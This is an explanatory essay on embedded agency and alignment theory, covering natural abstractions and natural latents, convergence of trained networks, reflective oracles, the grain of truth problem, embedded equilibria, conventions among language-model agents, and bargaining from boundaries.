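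An abstraction is a summary of a system that discards most of its detail but still supports reliable predictions about some of the system's properties. For example, the temperature of a gas leaves out the position and speed of every molecule, but together with a few other bulk quantities it is enough to predict the pressure.

### High-level models in the 2018 text

"Embedded Agency" covers abstraction in a subsection on high-level and multi-level models. Demski and Garrabrant compare an embedded agent to someone with several probabilistic models of the same world, some more accurate than others. Because its processing power is limited, the agent has to rely mostly on the less accurate models and decide when to switch to a more accurate one. The models may also contradict each other. This may not matter, since high-level models are approximations, or it may mean that one of the models needs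 revising. Demski and Garrabrant think standard probability theory offers little help with these problems.

The same subsection covers ontological crises, in which something an agent values turns out to be missing from a better model of the world. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models, so discoveries in physics do not threaten our values. For example, parents still love their children after learning that children consist of quarks. In a footnote, Demski and Garrabrant add that they would also like to know what happens to values when the high-level model changes radically.

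Abstraction therefore has the same grade as counterfactuals and logical uncertainty. In the 2018 text, Demski and Garrabrant ask how one agent should manage its own models, but not whether the world itself favours some abstractions, so that agents who learn about it separately arrive at the same ones. They come closest to comparing two minds when they discuss robust delegation, where a successor must respect the goals of an agent that is "not even using the right ontology". But they take the mismatch between the two ontologies for granted and do not ask how large it is likely to be.

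### Wentworth's reduction

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), Wentworth claimed that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. He offered this as an intuition rather than a proof, and applied it to each part of the 2018 list.

Wentworth began with world-models. An embedded agent's map is smaller than the territory, so it has to leave things out while still letting the agent answer some questions reliably. A street map of New York omits potholes and building fronts but still shows how far apart two places are. A theory of abstraction would explain which questions an agent can answer with a particular map, and in which territories a small map is enough to answer many questions. It would also explain how to combine maps, as a builder does when using a street map and a map of the water mains to decide where to dig. Wentworth thought the answers would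 deal directly with multi-level models and ontological crises.

Maps that affect their territory are harder. Demski and Garrabrant had imagined road builders who look at a map of their unfinished road and then build it somewhere else. Wentworth's example was a traffic app. If it sends every driver down the emptiest road, that road fills up, so the app may predict traffic best by choosing at random among several routes. This approach treats map-making as a game, but nobody has said what counts as winning. Wentworth expected to find the answer in a theory of maps that don't affect their territory, which was one of his main reasons for studying abstraction first.

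Decision theory adds the problem of counterfactuals. Wentworth's solution is to make the map a causal model, in which the agent can set its own output to any value and calculate the effects. Changes on the map must then correspond to changes in the territory, and the agent must recognise which parts of the map represent its own computation. In the five-and-ten problem, such an agent would set its output to "take the ten" and calculate that it gets ten dollars, without having to prove what it will actually do. The difficulty is now to find every place where its output appears. Wentworth leaves copies of the agent to later work on decision theory, but Demski and Garrabrant list copies among their open problems, so the reduction is incomplete here.

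To improve itself, an agent needs a map of its own map-making. If its goals refer to things on its old map, it has to translate those goals to the new one, and it may find that the things never corresponded to anything in the territory. Wentworth calls this "hard mode" and would postpone it until there is a theory of simpler maps. He grants that some kinds of self-improvement, such as making code run faster, do not inherently involve abstraction, and he expects those to be easier.

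Conflicts between subsystems happen inside the agent, so a theory of them has to describe the agent's internal parts. Wentworth concludes that the causal model must include the map-making process, and that the theory can't use anything uncomputable. The theory also needs a way to recognise other map-makers in the territory. He thinks recognising them matters for safety too, because designers would like to point at human beings and tell a machine to find out what they value and help them get it. The theory of abstraction therefore has to explain where agents are and how to recognise them, so the reduction now includes the problems of boundaries and goals but doesn't solve them.

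### Demski's reply

Demski replied in the comments that studying only maps that do not affect their territory might lead to the right theory. But he warned that leaving out self-reference allows many tempting simplifications, and that anticipating it would give researchers more guidance. For example, a forecast of a bank run can cause the run, so accuracy alone is not enough to judge a map that influences events.

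Demski was most worried that self-reference may change what kind of thing a belief is. Ordinarily, we can treat a statement as true or false and a belief as a degree of confidence in it. This doesn't work for the liar paradox, "This sentence is not true", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Reflective oracles, which are imaginary machines that answer questions about machines like themselves, avoid such paradoxes by sometimes answering at random. Demski didn't think this was obviously right, because being unsure of a fact may be fundamentally different from having to treat it as random because it depends on what one believes about it. If self-reference changes what a belief is, he added, it may also change what an abstraction is.

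Wentworth agreed that this was the right problem, but he was more confident that the answer would look like probability. He pointed out that discarding information can require randomness even without self-reference. Suppose you roll a 3 and a 5 and want to forget the sum of the two dice while remembering as much else as possible. You can pick a random pair of dice values for each of the other ten sums from 2 to 12, and remember only that your roll was one of these eleven pairs. Weighting each pair by how likely its sum was before the roll restores your original beliefs about the sum, but the method requires you to randomise your own memory.

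They also disagreed about where to start. Demski argued that an agent that cannot work out all the consequences of its beliefs can't be expected to get any single decision right, so theorists should study whether it improves over time. Wentworth wanted to begin with agents that take in information once and act once. He observed that people knew what cats wanted long before they knew anything about how cats evolved. Demski accepted that the simpler case could be easier to analyse, but thought that researchers had already found most of the easy results there. Wentworth's later work still began with the simpler case. Its central theorem is about observers whose beliefs do not affect what they observe, so it does not show whether Demski's warning was justified.

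### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be parts of a system. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent over these parts if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation.** The parts are independent of one another given $\Lambda$, so that $P(X_1,\dots,X_n\mid\Lambda)=\prod_i P(X_i\mid\Lambda)$.
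- **Redundancy.** One can recover $\Lambda$ even when ignoring any one of the parts.

For example, suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and someone flips it in three batches of 100. Until they know the bias, each batch is informative about the others. If the first has 22 heads, the second will almost certainly have around 20 and not around 80. Once they know the bias, the first batch gives no further information about the second, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also very nearly satisfies redundancy, because any two batches are almost always enough to identify it. A guess based on whether heads or tails are in the majority among those 200 flips is wrong with a probability of about $2\times10^{-21}$. The bias is therefore a natural latent to an extremely good approximation.

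Other variables fail at least one of the conditions:

| Variable | Are the batches independent given it? | Can one recover it while ignoring any one batch? |
|---|---|---|
| The bias | Yes | Yes, almost surely |
| A constant | No | Yes |
| The bias and the result of the first flip | Yes | No |
| All 300 results | Yes | No |
| The total number of heads | No | No |

A constant contains too little information, and the full record contains too much. The total number of heads also fails as a summary, because anyone who knows the total and the counts for two batches can calculate the count for the third, so the batches are not independent given the total. Wentworth and David Lorell discuss the same problem with dice in the comments on their earlier post *Natural Latents: The Math*.

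*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses a stronger form of redundancy, in which any single part must give about as much information about the latent as all the parts together. The average friendliness of a large crowd satisfies the weaker condition, because leaving out one person hardly changes it, but it fails the stronger one, because the average can't be inferred from any one person. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies the stronger condition, as long as each part is large enough to measure. So does the coin's bias when the flips are grouped into batches, since a guess based on a single batch is wrong only about once in 75 billion times. The grouping is needed because one flip gives little information about the bias.

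### When one mind can translate another's concepts

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use the stronger condition to ask when one reasoner's concepts must be translatable into another's. They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, and make two assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob divide some part of the world into the same observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and assign the same probabilities to them.
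2. Alice's latent $\Lambda_A$ makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent in her model, and Bob's latent $\Lambda_B$ does the same in his.

The theorem is that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. This means $X_1$ alone and $X_2$ alone must each determine it.

To see why this is sufficient, suppose $\Lambda_A$ can be calculated from either observable. Given any value of Bob's latent $\Lambda_B$, the two observables are independent, so anything calculated from $X_1$ is independent of anything calculated from $X_2$. Since $\Lambda_A$ can be calculated from both, it must be independent of itself, which is possible only if it is constant. Each value of $\Lambda_B$ therefore allows only one value of $\Lambda_A$, so $\Lambda_A$ is a function of $\Lambda_B$.

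The condition is also necessary, because Bob might use $X_1$ itself as his latent. He is allowed to, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent given $X_1$. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$, and by the same argument it must be a function of $X_2$. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two latents are the same variable under different names. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* calls such a variable a natural Schelling point for communication, meaning a choice that both sides would make without agreeing on it first.

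The exact theorem would be of little use, because exact natural latents are rare. Even the coin has none. Every sequence of flips is possible with either bias, so no batch can reveal the bias with certainty. The theorem therefore has an approximate version. Write $H(A\mid B)$ for the uncertainty about $A$, in bits, of someone who knows $B$, and $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda_B)$ for the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share given Bob's latent. Then

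$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\;\le\; I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda_B)+H(\Lambda_A\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda_A\mid X_2).$$

In the coin example, one batch leaves about $5\times10^{-11}$ bits of uncertainty about the bias. If Bob's latent makes the batches exactly independent, it leaves at most about $10^{-10}$ bits of uncertainty about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell give a less extreme example, in which the coin's bias could be anything between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer from the first, mostly because the coin might be nearly fair. By the theorem, the bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer.

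This tolerance covers errors in mediation and redundancy, but not always errors in the assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. The gap is serious because no two real minds agree exactly, and a machine might predict much better than a person.

Wentworth and Lorell's older definition allowed latents that contain irrelevant noise. They wanted to prove that whenever an approximate noisy latent exists, a comparably good noiseless one exists too. They published a proof in 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step was invalid and they could not repair it. A new proof followed in August 2026. A comment on *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* shows that one stronger version of the claim is false. A noisy latent can contain one of two summaries, chosen at random, and a noiseless latent cannot always match this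 mixture without mediating slightly less well. The 2025 translation theorem does not depend on this result, because it already requires the observables to determine the latent.

### Pointing at a concept inside a machine

Suppose that people's concept of a tree is redundant across several parts of the world, and that a machine's latent variables account for all the dependence between those parts. If people and the machine make the same predictions about the parts, the concept is a function of the machine's variables, even if those variables are unfamiliar. The human concept need not satisfy mediation. Someone who found the function could use it to specify a goal about trees without defining a tree, and to extract the machine's information about trees that nobody has seen. This assumes that the machine has a model of the world, though some theorists argue that one can recover such a model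 from the policy of any sufficiently capable agent.

The same argument partly addresses ontological crises. If a concept in an old theory is a natural latent, it survives in any new theory that makes the same predictions about the relevant observations and explains how those observations depend on each other. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether their concepts will carry over into theories that don't exist yet, as Newtonian gravity carried over into general relativity. A machine whose goal referred to such a concept could find that concept again in its new model.

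However, the theorem only establishes that a translation exists. It provides no way to find the translation inside a large network, and the translation could be very complicated. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that someone would still have to discover which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world. Some things people care about may not be natural latents, because ordinary observations do not determine them. One example might be whether an apology was sincere.

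Some obviously shared concepts do not seem to fit either. One reader asked where the number three is in a room with a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor. The number cannot be seen in any single object, yet any mind that can count would presumably have the concept. One could look for three in a large collection of triples instead, but the concept applies to any three things, however unrelated. Being a natural latent may therefore be only one way for a concept to be shared.

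### The 2023 critique

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work on abstraction. At the time his theory was mostly about information that reaches distant parts of a system or appears in many places at once, and he had usually sketched his proofs informally. The reviewers wrote out some of the proofs in full and listed what they thought was missing. Wentworth accepted much of their criticism, and the 2025 theorem has since resolved some of it.

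| Criticism | Wentworth's response in 2023 | Position after the 2025 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| The theorems concern infinite limits, but real abstractions occur in finite systems | Agreed | The theorem covers finite systems and gives error bounds |
| The results do not explain how a mind encodes an abstraction | Agreed, and said this was now his main work | The theorem shows that a translation exists but not how to find it |
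| The definitions depend on the choice of variables | Replied that the local structure of the universe picks out the right variables | The theorem assumes that both reasoners divide the observables in the same way |
| There have been few experiments | Said that he had run simple checks on small image networks and was looking for the right definitions first | The paper includes a calculated example but no test on a trained network |

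The disagreement over variables is the most important, because the same problem affects tests for boundaries and goals. Wentworth argued that nobody would sensibly use a variable that mixes the states of five distant patches of space, so different minds should divide the world in roughly the same way. A defender of the idea added in a later discussion that an embedded agent has little choice, because its sensors and limbs are in particular places. One of the three reviewers answered Wentworth with a counterexample from physics. It is reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, but the centre of mass depends on all the particles at once. Locality probably excludes most bizarre descriptions, but this example suggests that it leaves more than one sensible one.

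Chan, Lang and Jenner were also unsure that safe AI required a theory of abstraction as a first step. They pointed out that researchers studying the insides of networks were already making progress on whether different systems learn the same concepts. Wentworth thought the need for such a theory becomes clear only to people who have repeatedly tried and failed to solve the basic problems of agency. This may be true, but it gives other people no reason to agree. Another reader observed that a claim about what all minds learn needs a theory of what a mind can learn from limited data with limited computation. The 2025 theorem does not provide one, because it assumes two reasoners who have already finished learning.

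Few people work on these questions. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. The work it lists includes *Condensation*, a separate theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, who also raised the objection about moving agents and Markov blankets.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

The empirical claim behind this work is the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against it, describes it as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge on the same relatively simple summaries of the world. "A wide variety" is so vague that the claim is hard to refute, because a defender can treat any two systems that fail to converge as exceptions.

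Wentworth and Lorell think there is already ample evidence that different minds converge on the same abstractions. Babies learn new words from only a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the possible meanings before they heard the words. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and engineers can often merge parts of different networks. But most of these networks learned from what people chose to write about and photograph, so they may have learned human abstractions from people rather than from the world. AlphaZero is better evidence, because it learned chess by playing against itself and still acquired concepts that human players use. But people invented the rules of chess, and those rules determined everything in AlphaZero's world.

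Direct comparisons between networks have given mixed results. Image networks with different designs often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But an early study of convergence by Li and colleagues found that some features appeared in one network and not in others. In 2019 McCoy, Min and Linzen found that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks on a task from group theory, a branch of algebra, and found that the networks learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the data in the same order. Natural abstractions should be easiest to find in a task with such a clean mathematical structure, so this result counts against a strong version of the hypothesis.

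In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that capable networks are converging on a shared model of reality, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. In 2025 Liu Ziyin and colleagues proved a perfect form of this for one simple kind of network, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a table of numbers. Even if two such networks differ in width and depth and learn from different data, every layer of one will end up with the same representation as every layer of the other, up to a rotation. A rotation changes the individual numbers but preserves the distances and angles between the representations of different inputs. Ziyin and Chuang explain the proof in a later note.

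This result may not support the idea that the world favours certain abstractions. Ziyin and Chuang note that most of the solutions that fit the training data best do not match in this way. The networks converge because stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps, finds only the solutions that do. If real networks converge for the same reason, their agreement is better evidence about how people train them than about the world, and we should not expect it to extend to brains or to machines that learn differently. Ziyin and Chuang also identify at least six ways the convergence can break down.

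Two networks could share an abstraction even if their representations look quite different. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that some function converts one natural latent into another, but that function may be far more complicated than a rotation. Networks could also have similar representations that contain no natural latent, because no variable in them satisfies both mediation and redundancy. To test the theory, researchers would have to check those two conditions directly in networks that make nearly the same predictions, preferably ones that differ in both how they learned and what they learned from.

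## What changes when there are several agents?

Two minds that share all their concepts can still want different things, and the best choice for one may depend on what the other does. Demski and Garrabrant deal with this mainly under decision theory. Besides copies and predictions of the agent, they list reasoning about other agents, extortion and coordination. These last three appear in the 2018 text only as list entries, so they count as passing mentions.

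When Demski and Garrabrant discuss another agent at length, they treat it as a difficulty for one agent's choice. In one example, Alice draws a card, which is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability $p$ that the card is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars, and Bob's own losses give him a reason to state his true belief. If Alice draws a low card and shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar each time she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say 1/2, and she loses 25 cents every time. Before the draw, Alice would therefore want to commit to secrecy. The puzzle is how she should take account of a card she did not draw. Bob only makes forecasts, and Demski and Garrabrant do not ask here what would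 be good for both players or how they might agree on it.

Demski and Garrabrant address this more directly in the section on self-reference, which they added soon after the first posting. They observe that game theorists cannot make each agent larger than its world when the world contains other agents like it. Game theorists therefore need a different notion of rationality, but they get it by dividing the world into "agent" parts and "non-agent" parts and treating the agents as a special case. Demski and Garrabrant call this "almost as bad as dualistic models of agency". They would like a theory in which an agent learns about other agents the same way it learns about everything else.

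### The grain of truth problem

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who could predict her opponent's moves would always win, so two players who are both trying to win can't both do this. Game theory avoids the contradiction with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. In this game's equilibrium, each player chooses each move with probability 1/3. However, the equilibrium assumes that the players already know each other's strategies, and a theory of learning has to explain how they could find out.

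In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game, see every move and always choose a best response to their beliefs. They showed that these players end up playing approximately a Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs have a grain of truth, meaning that they give some positive probability to what the other players actually do.

This condition resembles realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is in a reasoner's set, but it is harder to satisfy. In an ordinary environment, realizability may be false, but one can usually assume it without contradiction. When the environment includes other learners, the assumption may be inconsistent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a game between two players, here called Ruth and Sam. Each considers a set of strategies that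 the other might be using. Ruth works out the best response to her beliefs about Sam, but this response may not be in Sam's set. If Sam adds it, his beliefs change, and his own best response may become one that Ruth has not considered. If she then adds that strategy, her best response may change again. To avoid this cycle, they need sets that already contain the best responses to beliefs about those same sets.

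AIXI does not have such a set. AIXI is uncomputable, so a world containing a second AIXI is not among the computable environments that the first considers. Two agents also can't solve the problem by simulating each other, because each simulation would contain another simulation, without end.

### How reflective oracles help

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed a general solution in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer. Oracles normally form a hierarchy, because questions about machines that use one oracle require a stronger oracle. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that use that same oracle. Each question has the form "is the probability that machine $T$ outputs 1 greater than $q$?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $q$ and no if it is below, but may answer at random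 if the probability is exactly $q$.

The oracle avoids paradox because it is allowed to randomise. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine itself will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer suggests. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the machine outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

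The same mechanism produces equilibria. Suppose Ruth and Sam each put down a coin, and Ruth wins if the coins match while Sam wins if they differ. Ruth asks the oracle whether Sam is more likely than not to play heads, and copies the answer. Sam asks the same about Ruth and does the opposite. If Ruth were more likely to play heads, Sam would certainly play tails, so Ruth would certainly play tails too, which contradicts the assumption. A similar contradiction follows if she is more likely to play tails. With any reflective oracle, both players must therefore play heads exactly half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium.

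In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this idea to solve the grain of truth problem for agents like AIXI. Their agents' hypotheses are all the environments that a machine with access to the oracle could produce. An agent that reasons about this set can itself run on such a machine, so the set includes worlds that contain other agents of the same kind. They also showed that a computer can approximate some reflective oracles with guesses that approach the right values, although it cannot compute how close each guess is.

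Demski and Garrabrant welcome reflective oracles for removing the split between agents and everything else, by treating both as computations with access to the oracle. They also point out that agents that use these oracles need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their own beliefs. Reflective oracles therefore address the difficulty that an embedded agent's world contains others like it, but not the limits of an agent much smaller than its world.

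### Agents that predict themselves

The agents of 2016 still treat their own choices as separate from the world they are learning about. Meulemans and colleagues, including AIXI's creator Marcus Hutter, remove this separation and cite "Embedded Agency" as a reason for doing so.

An AIXI hypothesis is an environment, which gives the probability of each observation after each action. In the new theory, a hypothesis is a universe, which also gives the probability of each of the agent's own actions. The agent's overall prediction $\rho$ is an average over universes, weighted by how probable it considers each one. When the agent acts, it updates these weights on its action as well as on what it then observes. If $h$ is the history so far and $G$ is the total reward to come, with later rewards counting for less, the agent chooses an action that maximises

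$$\mathbb{E}_\rho\,[\,G \mid h, a\,],$$

on the assumption that it will choose its later actions in the same way.

This is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. The two theories disagree in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which Emmy Model 1 and Emmy Model 2 could play. Each robot cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other robot does, defecting brings 1 more, so causal decision theory recommends it. But an Emmy who knows that the other robot runs the same program can treat her cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate, and mutual cooperation is better for her than mutual defection.

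The main theorems rest on two assumptions. The first is a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent itself. The second, which Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty, is that the agent gives every possible history some positive probability. Without it, the agent might have to divide by zero when considering an action it was sure not to take, as in the five-and-ten problem. They then prove four results:

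1. The agent's predictions of its own actions and of everything else approach the true probabilities, even when other agents keep learning and changing.
2. When such agents play a repeated game and see every move, they come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent's strategy is best by its own beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything that actually happens.
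3. If the agents also start with identical beliefs, their play approaches an embedded equilibrium. Here each strategy must be best by a shared standard for what would happen if somebody behaved differently.
4. There is a predictor whose hypotheses include universes containing agents that consult the predictor itself.

The fourth result shows that the grain of truth can be achieved. Meulemans and colleagues call the predictor a reflective universal inductor and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles, though they also adapt those oracles to the new setting. Agents using the inductor can consult it only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can plan indefinitely far ahead.

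An agent with a model of itself can also plan with less computation. It looks one step ahead and uses that model to predict what it will do afterward. Once it has learned that it always looks one step ahead, its prediction already includes one step of planning, so it is in effect looking two steps ahead. As it keeps learning, this effective lookahead grows. Proving that this process leads to optimal planning requires an extra condition, which Meulemans and colleagues show fails for the kind of prior AIXI uses. They avoid the condition by making the agent explicitly plan further ahead over time.

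### How copies come to cooperate

The twin prisoner's dilemma usually assumes that the players know they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues study a case in which the players have to find this out. Two identical agents play the game repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being its copy and $1-\alpha$ to the other being an independent draw from the same range of strategies.

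With the payoffs above, the agent should cooperate once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. If the other is a copy, cooperating brings 2 instead of 1. If not, cooperating costs 1 whatever the other does. The agents really are identical, so they always make the same move, and each matching move makes the copy hypothesis more probable. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a strategy drawn at random would defect in each of the first $k$ rounds against an opponent who also defects. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

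$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

For example, suppose that $m_1=0.5$, $m_2=0.3$ and $m_3=0.2$, and that one strategy in ten would defect forever, so that $m_k$ never falls below 0.1.

| Rounds of mutual defection | Probability of a copy if $\alpha=0.2$ | Probability of a copy if $\alpha=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
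| Without limit | (cooperation has begun) | 0.34 |

Agents that start with $\alpha = 0.2$ defect three times and then cooperate forever. Agents that start with $\alpha = 0.05$ defect forever, even though they are also copies and their predictions become just as accurate. The threshold in this example is $\alpha \approx 0.09$.

The outcome therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a large $\alpha$, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that the simplicity prior always links an agent's beliefs about its own strategy to its beliefs about its environment, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong. The first proof uses a family of universes that they admit is contrived, and the second covers any strategies and environments that share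 recognisable parts. But whether two particular agents cooperate depends on how strong the link is between them, and neither proof shows this.

Cooperation is also weak evidence that an agent has recognised itself in another. In a companion example, two ordinary agents without linked beliefs initially assign some probability to their environment copying their move. They come to cooperate in much the same way, because each thinks its own cooperation causes the other's. The belief is false, but nothing they observe will contradict it.

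### What the agents never find out

In a repeated game with known payoffs, an agent can be wrong only about how others would respond, but in the general setting it can also be wrong about the rewards of actions it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in the general setting *any* set of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For instance, an agent convinced that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous never makes one, so it never discovers its mistake. On its own, the convergence theorem for the general setting therefore rules out almost no behaviour.

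The agent in the five-and-ten problem is a case of this kind. It takes the five because it believes the ten would bring it nothing, and since it never takes the ten, all its beliefs about what actually happens are true. The grain of uncertainty prevents division by zero, but as Demski and Garrabrant warned, a well-defined hypothetical may still not be sensible. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents must explore to correct such beliefs, but leave the task of adapting existing exploration methods to agents with linked beliefs for later work.

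The shared standard in the third theorem has a related weakness. Somebody has to supply a probability distribution over how the agents' strategies may depend on each other before the theory can determine what would happen if one twin defected. Mutual cooperation in a single round is an embedded equilibrium if the distribution links the twins' strategies, but only mutual defection is if it treats them as independent. The theory works out the consequences of a view about counterfactuals without showing which view is right. The theory also keeps one dualistic feature. Every universe is a sequence whose items are already labelled as the agent's actions or observations, so although the agent is now part of the world, its input and output channels are as well defined as Alexei's.

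### Which equilibrium will they reach?

The problems so far concern how each agent predicts and chooses, but other questions concern the group as a whole. "Coordination" and "extortion" in the 2018 list could cover some of these, but the list does not describe the problems.

Many games have several equilibria, and a theory of individual rationality often does not select one. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each keeps to the left if the other is more likely than not to do so. Both consult the same reflective oracle, so their expectations agree. One consistent oracle leads both to keep left, another leads both to keep right, and a third leads each to choose at random, so that they block each other half the time. The definition of a reflective oracle does not determine which of these the drivers share.

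Without an oracle, a group can settle on a convention through its history. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents. They repeatedly paired agents at random, asked both to choose a name from a list, and rewarded them if the names matched. Each agent remembered only a few of its own recent encounters, but the groups still settled on a shared name. The experiments also found two effects that testing agents one at a time would have missed. Some names won much more often than others even when single agents had shown no preference between them, and a small group of agents that always used a different name could overturn an established convention.

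All the names were equally good, so the agents had no reason to disagree about which to adopt. In other games, they have such a reason. If the prisoner's dilemma is repeated indefinitely and the players care enough about the future, they can keep up mutual cooperation by threatening to defect forever after any betrayal, and each then averages 2 per round. But the same threat can support a repeating three-round cycle in which both cooperate for two rounds and only the first player defects in the third. The first player then averages $7/3$ and the second $4/3$, which is still more than the 1 the second would get from permanent defection. Results known as folk theorems show that repeated games generally have a great many such equilibria, and the players must somehow choose among them even though they prefer different ones.

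### Who bargains from what fallback?

Bargaining theory tries to say which agreement the parties will or should choose. The best-known answer, from the mathematician John Nash, depends on the disagreement point, the outcome each party falls back on if bargaining fails. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be what the two parties get from an agreement, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ what they get without one. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, $(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)$. If they are dividing 10 units and each party's utility is simply the number of units it gets, then

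$$u_1=\frac{10+d_1-d_2}{2}, \qquad u_2=\frac{10-d_1+d_2}{2}.$$

The parties first gain what they could have had anyway and then split the rest equally. A party can therefore do better by making the other's fallback worse:

| Situation | Fallbacks | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No threats | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| The first party credibly threatens harm of 4 | 0 and −4 | 7 and 3 |
| The same threat would cost the first party 1 to carry out | −1 and −4 | 6.5 and 3.5 |
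| Both threaten harm of 4 | −4 and −4 | 5 and 5 |

In the second row, the first party gains 2 units just by making a believable threat. The third row shows that a threat helps the party making it as long as carrying it out would hurt the other party more. In the last row, the threats cancel out, but each party would now lose 4 units if they failed to agree.

Critch points out that the usual theory treats the disagreement point as a constant, although what happens outside a negotiation often depends on what happens inside it. For example, someone who receives a serious threat during a business deal may go to the police, which changes the other party's fallback. Nash recognised this limitation in 1953. A fallback is fixed only if something protects it. For many people that is their home, where they can go and mind their own business if talks fail. If such a boundary prevents the first party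 from doing the harm, the second party's fallback returns to 0 and the agreement returns to 5 and 5. Critch therefore proposes that theorists find the disagreement point by looking at which boundaries already exist.

The proposal explains why people value rules against threats and trespass even when nobody breaks them, since the rules affect the terms of every agreement. But boundaries may not always determine a fallback. Someone could buy the only other well in a village and worsen a neighbour's alternative without crossing any boundary around the neighbour. The parties may also be negotiating over the boundaries themselves, as when states fight over territory. They then need to agree on whose boundary is where before the theory can be used to determine their fallback.

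Boundaries can also matter because they keep information in. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* borrows an example from Dennett, in which someone sells a used computer. The seller hopes for 500 to 800 dollars and the buyer would pay 400 to 600, so they might settle on 550, which is also Nash's solution if 500 and 600 are their limits. But a buyer who is good at reading faces may notice that the seller is already pleased and push the price down. The seller's fallback is the same as before, but the buyer now knows more about it. The seller therefore has a reason to hide this information, just as Alice had a reason to hide her card from Bob.

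The essay argues that norms against this kind of intrusion will spread, because poker players who find that a table tolerates deception will leave for another. This works only for players who have another table to go to. Players with the worst alternatives gain most from such norms but are least able to leave.

### Can systems that are each aligned do harm together?

Suppose two firms each own an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants, and the two systems play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If each system takes the other's choice as given, both defect and each firm gets a payoff of 1, although both firms would have preferred the 2 they would each get if both systems cooperated. Neither system has misunderstood or disobeyed its owner, so making either more faithful would not help.

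*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), by Critch and David Krueger, is organised around this kind of problem. It classifies cases by how many people delegate work and to how many AI systems. Critch and Krueger argue that solving the simplest case, with one person and one system, would leave serious risks from the others. In the 2018 list, robust delegation mostly concerns one initial agent and one successor. Subsystem alignment involves several agents, but they are parts of a single agent whose goal is the standard for judging them. Two firms have no such common goal, so the list does not cover whether their aligned systems could do harm together.

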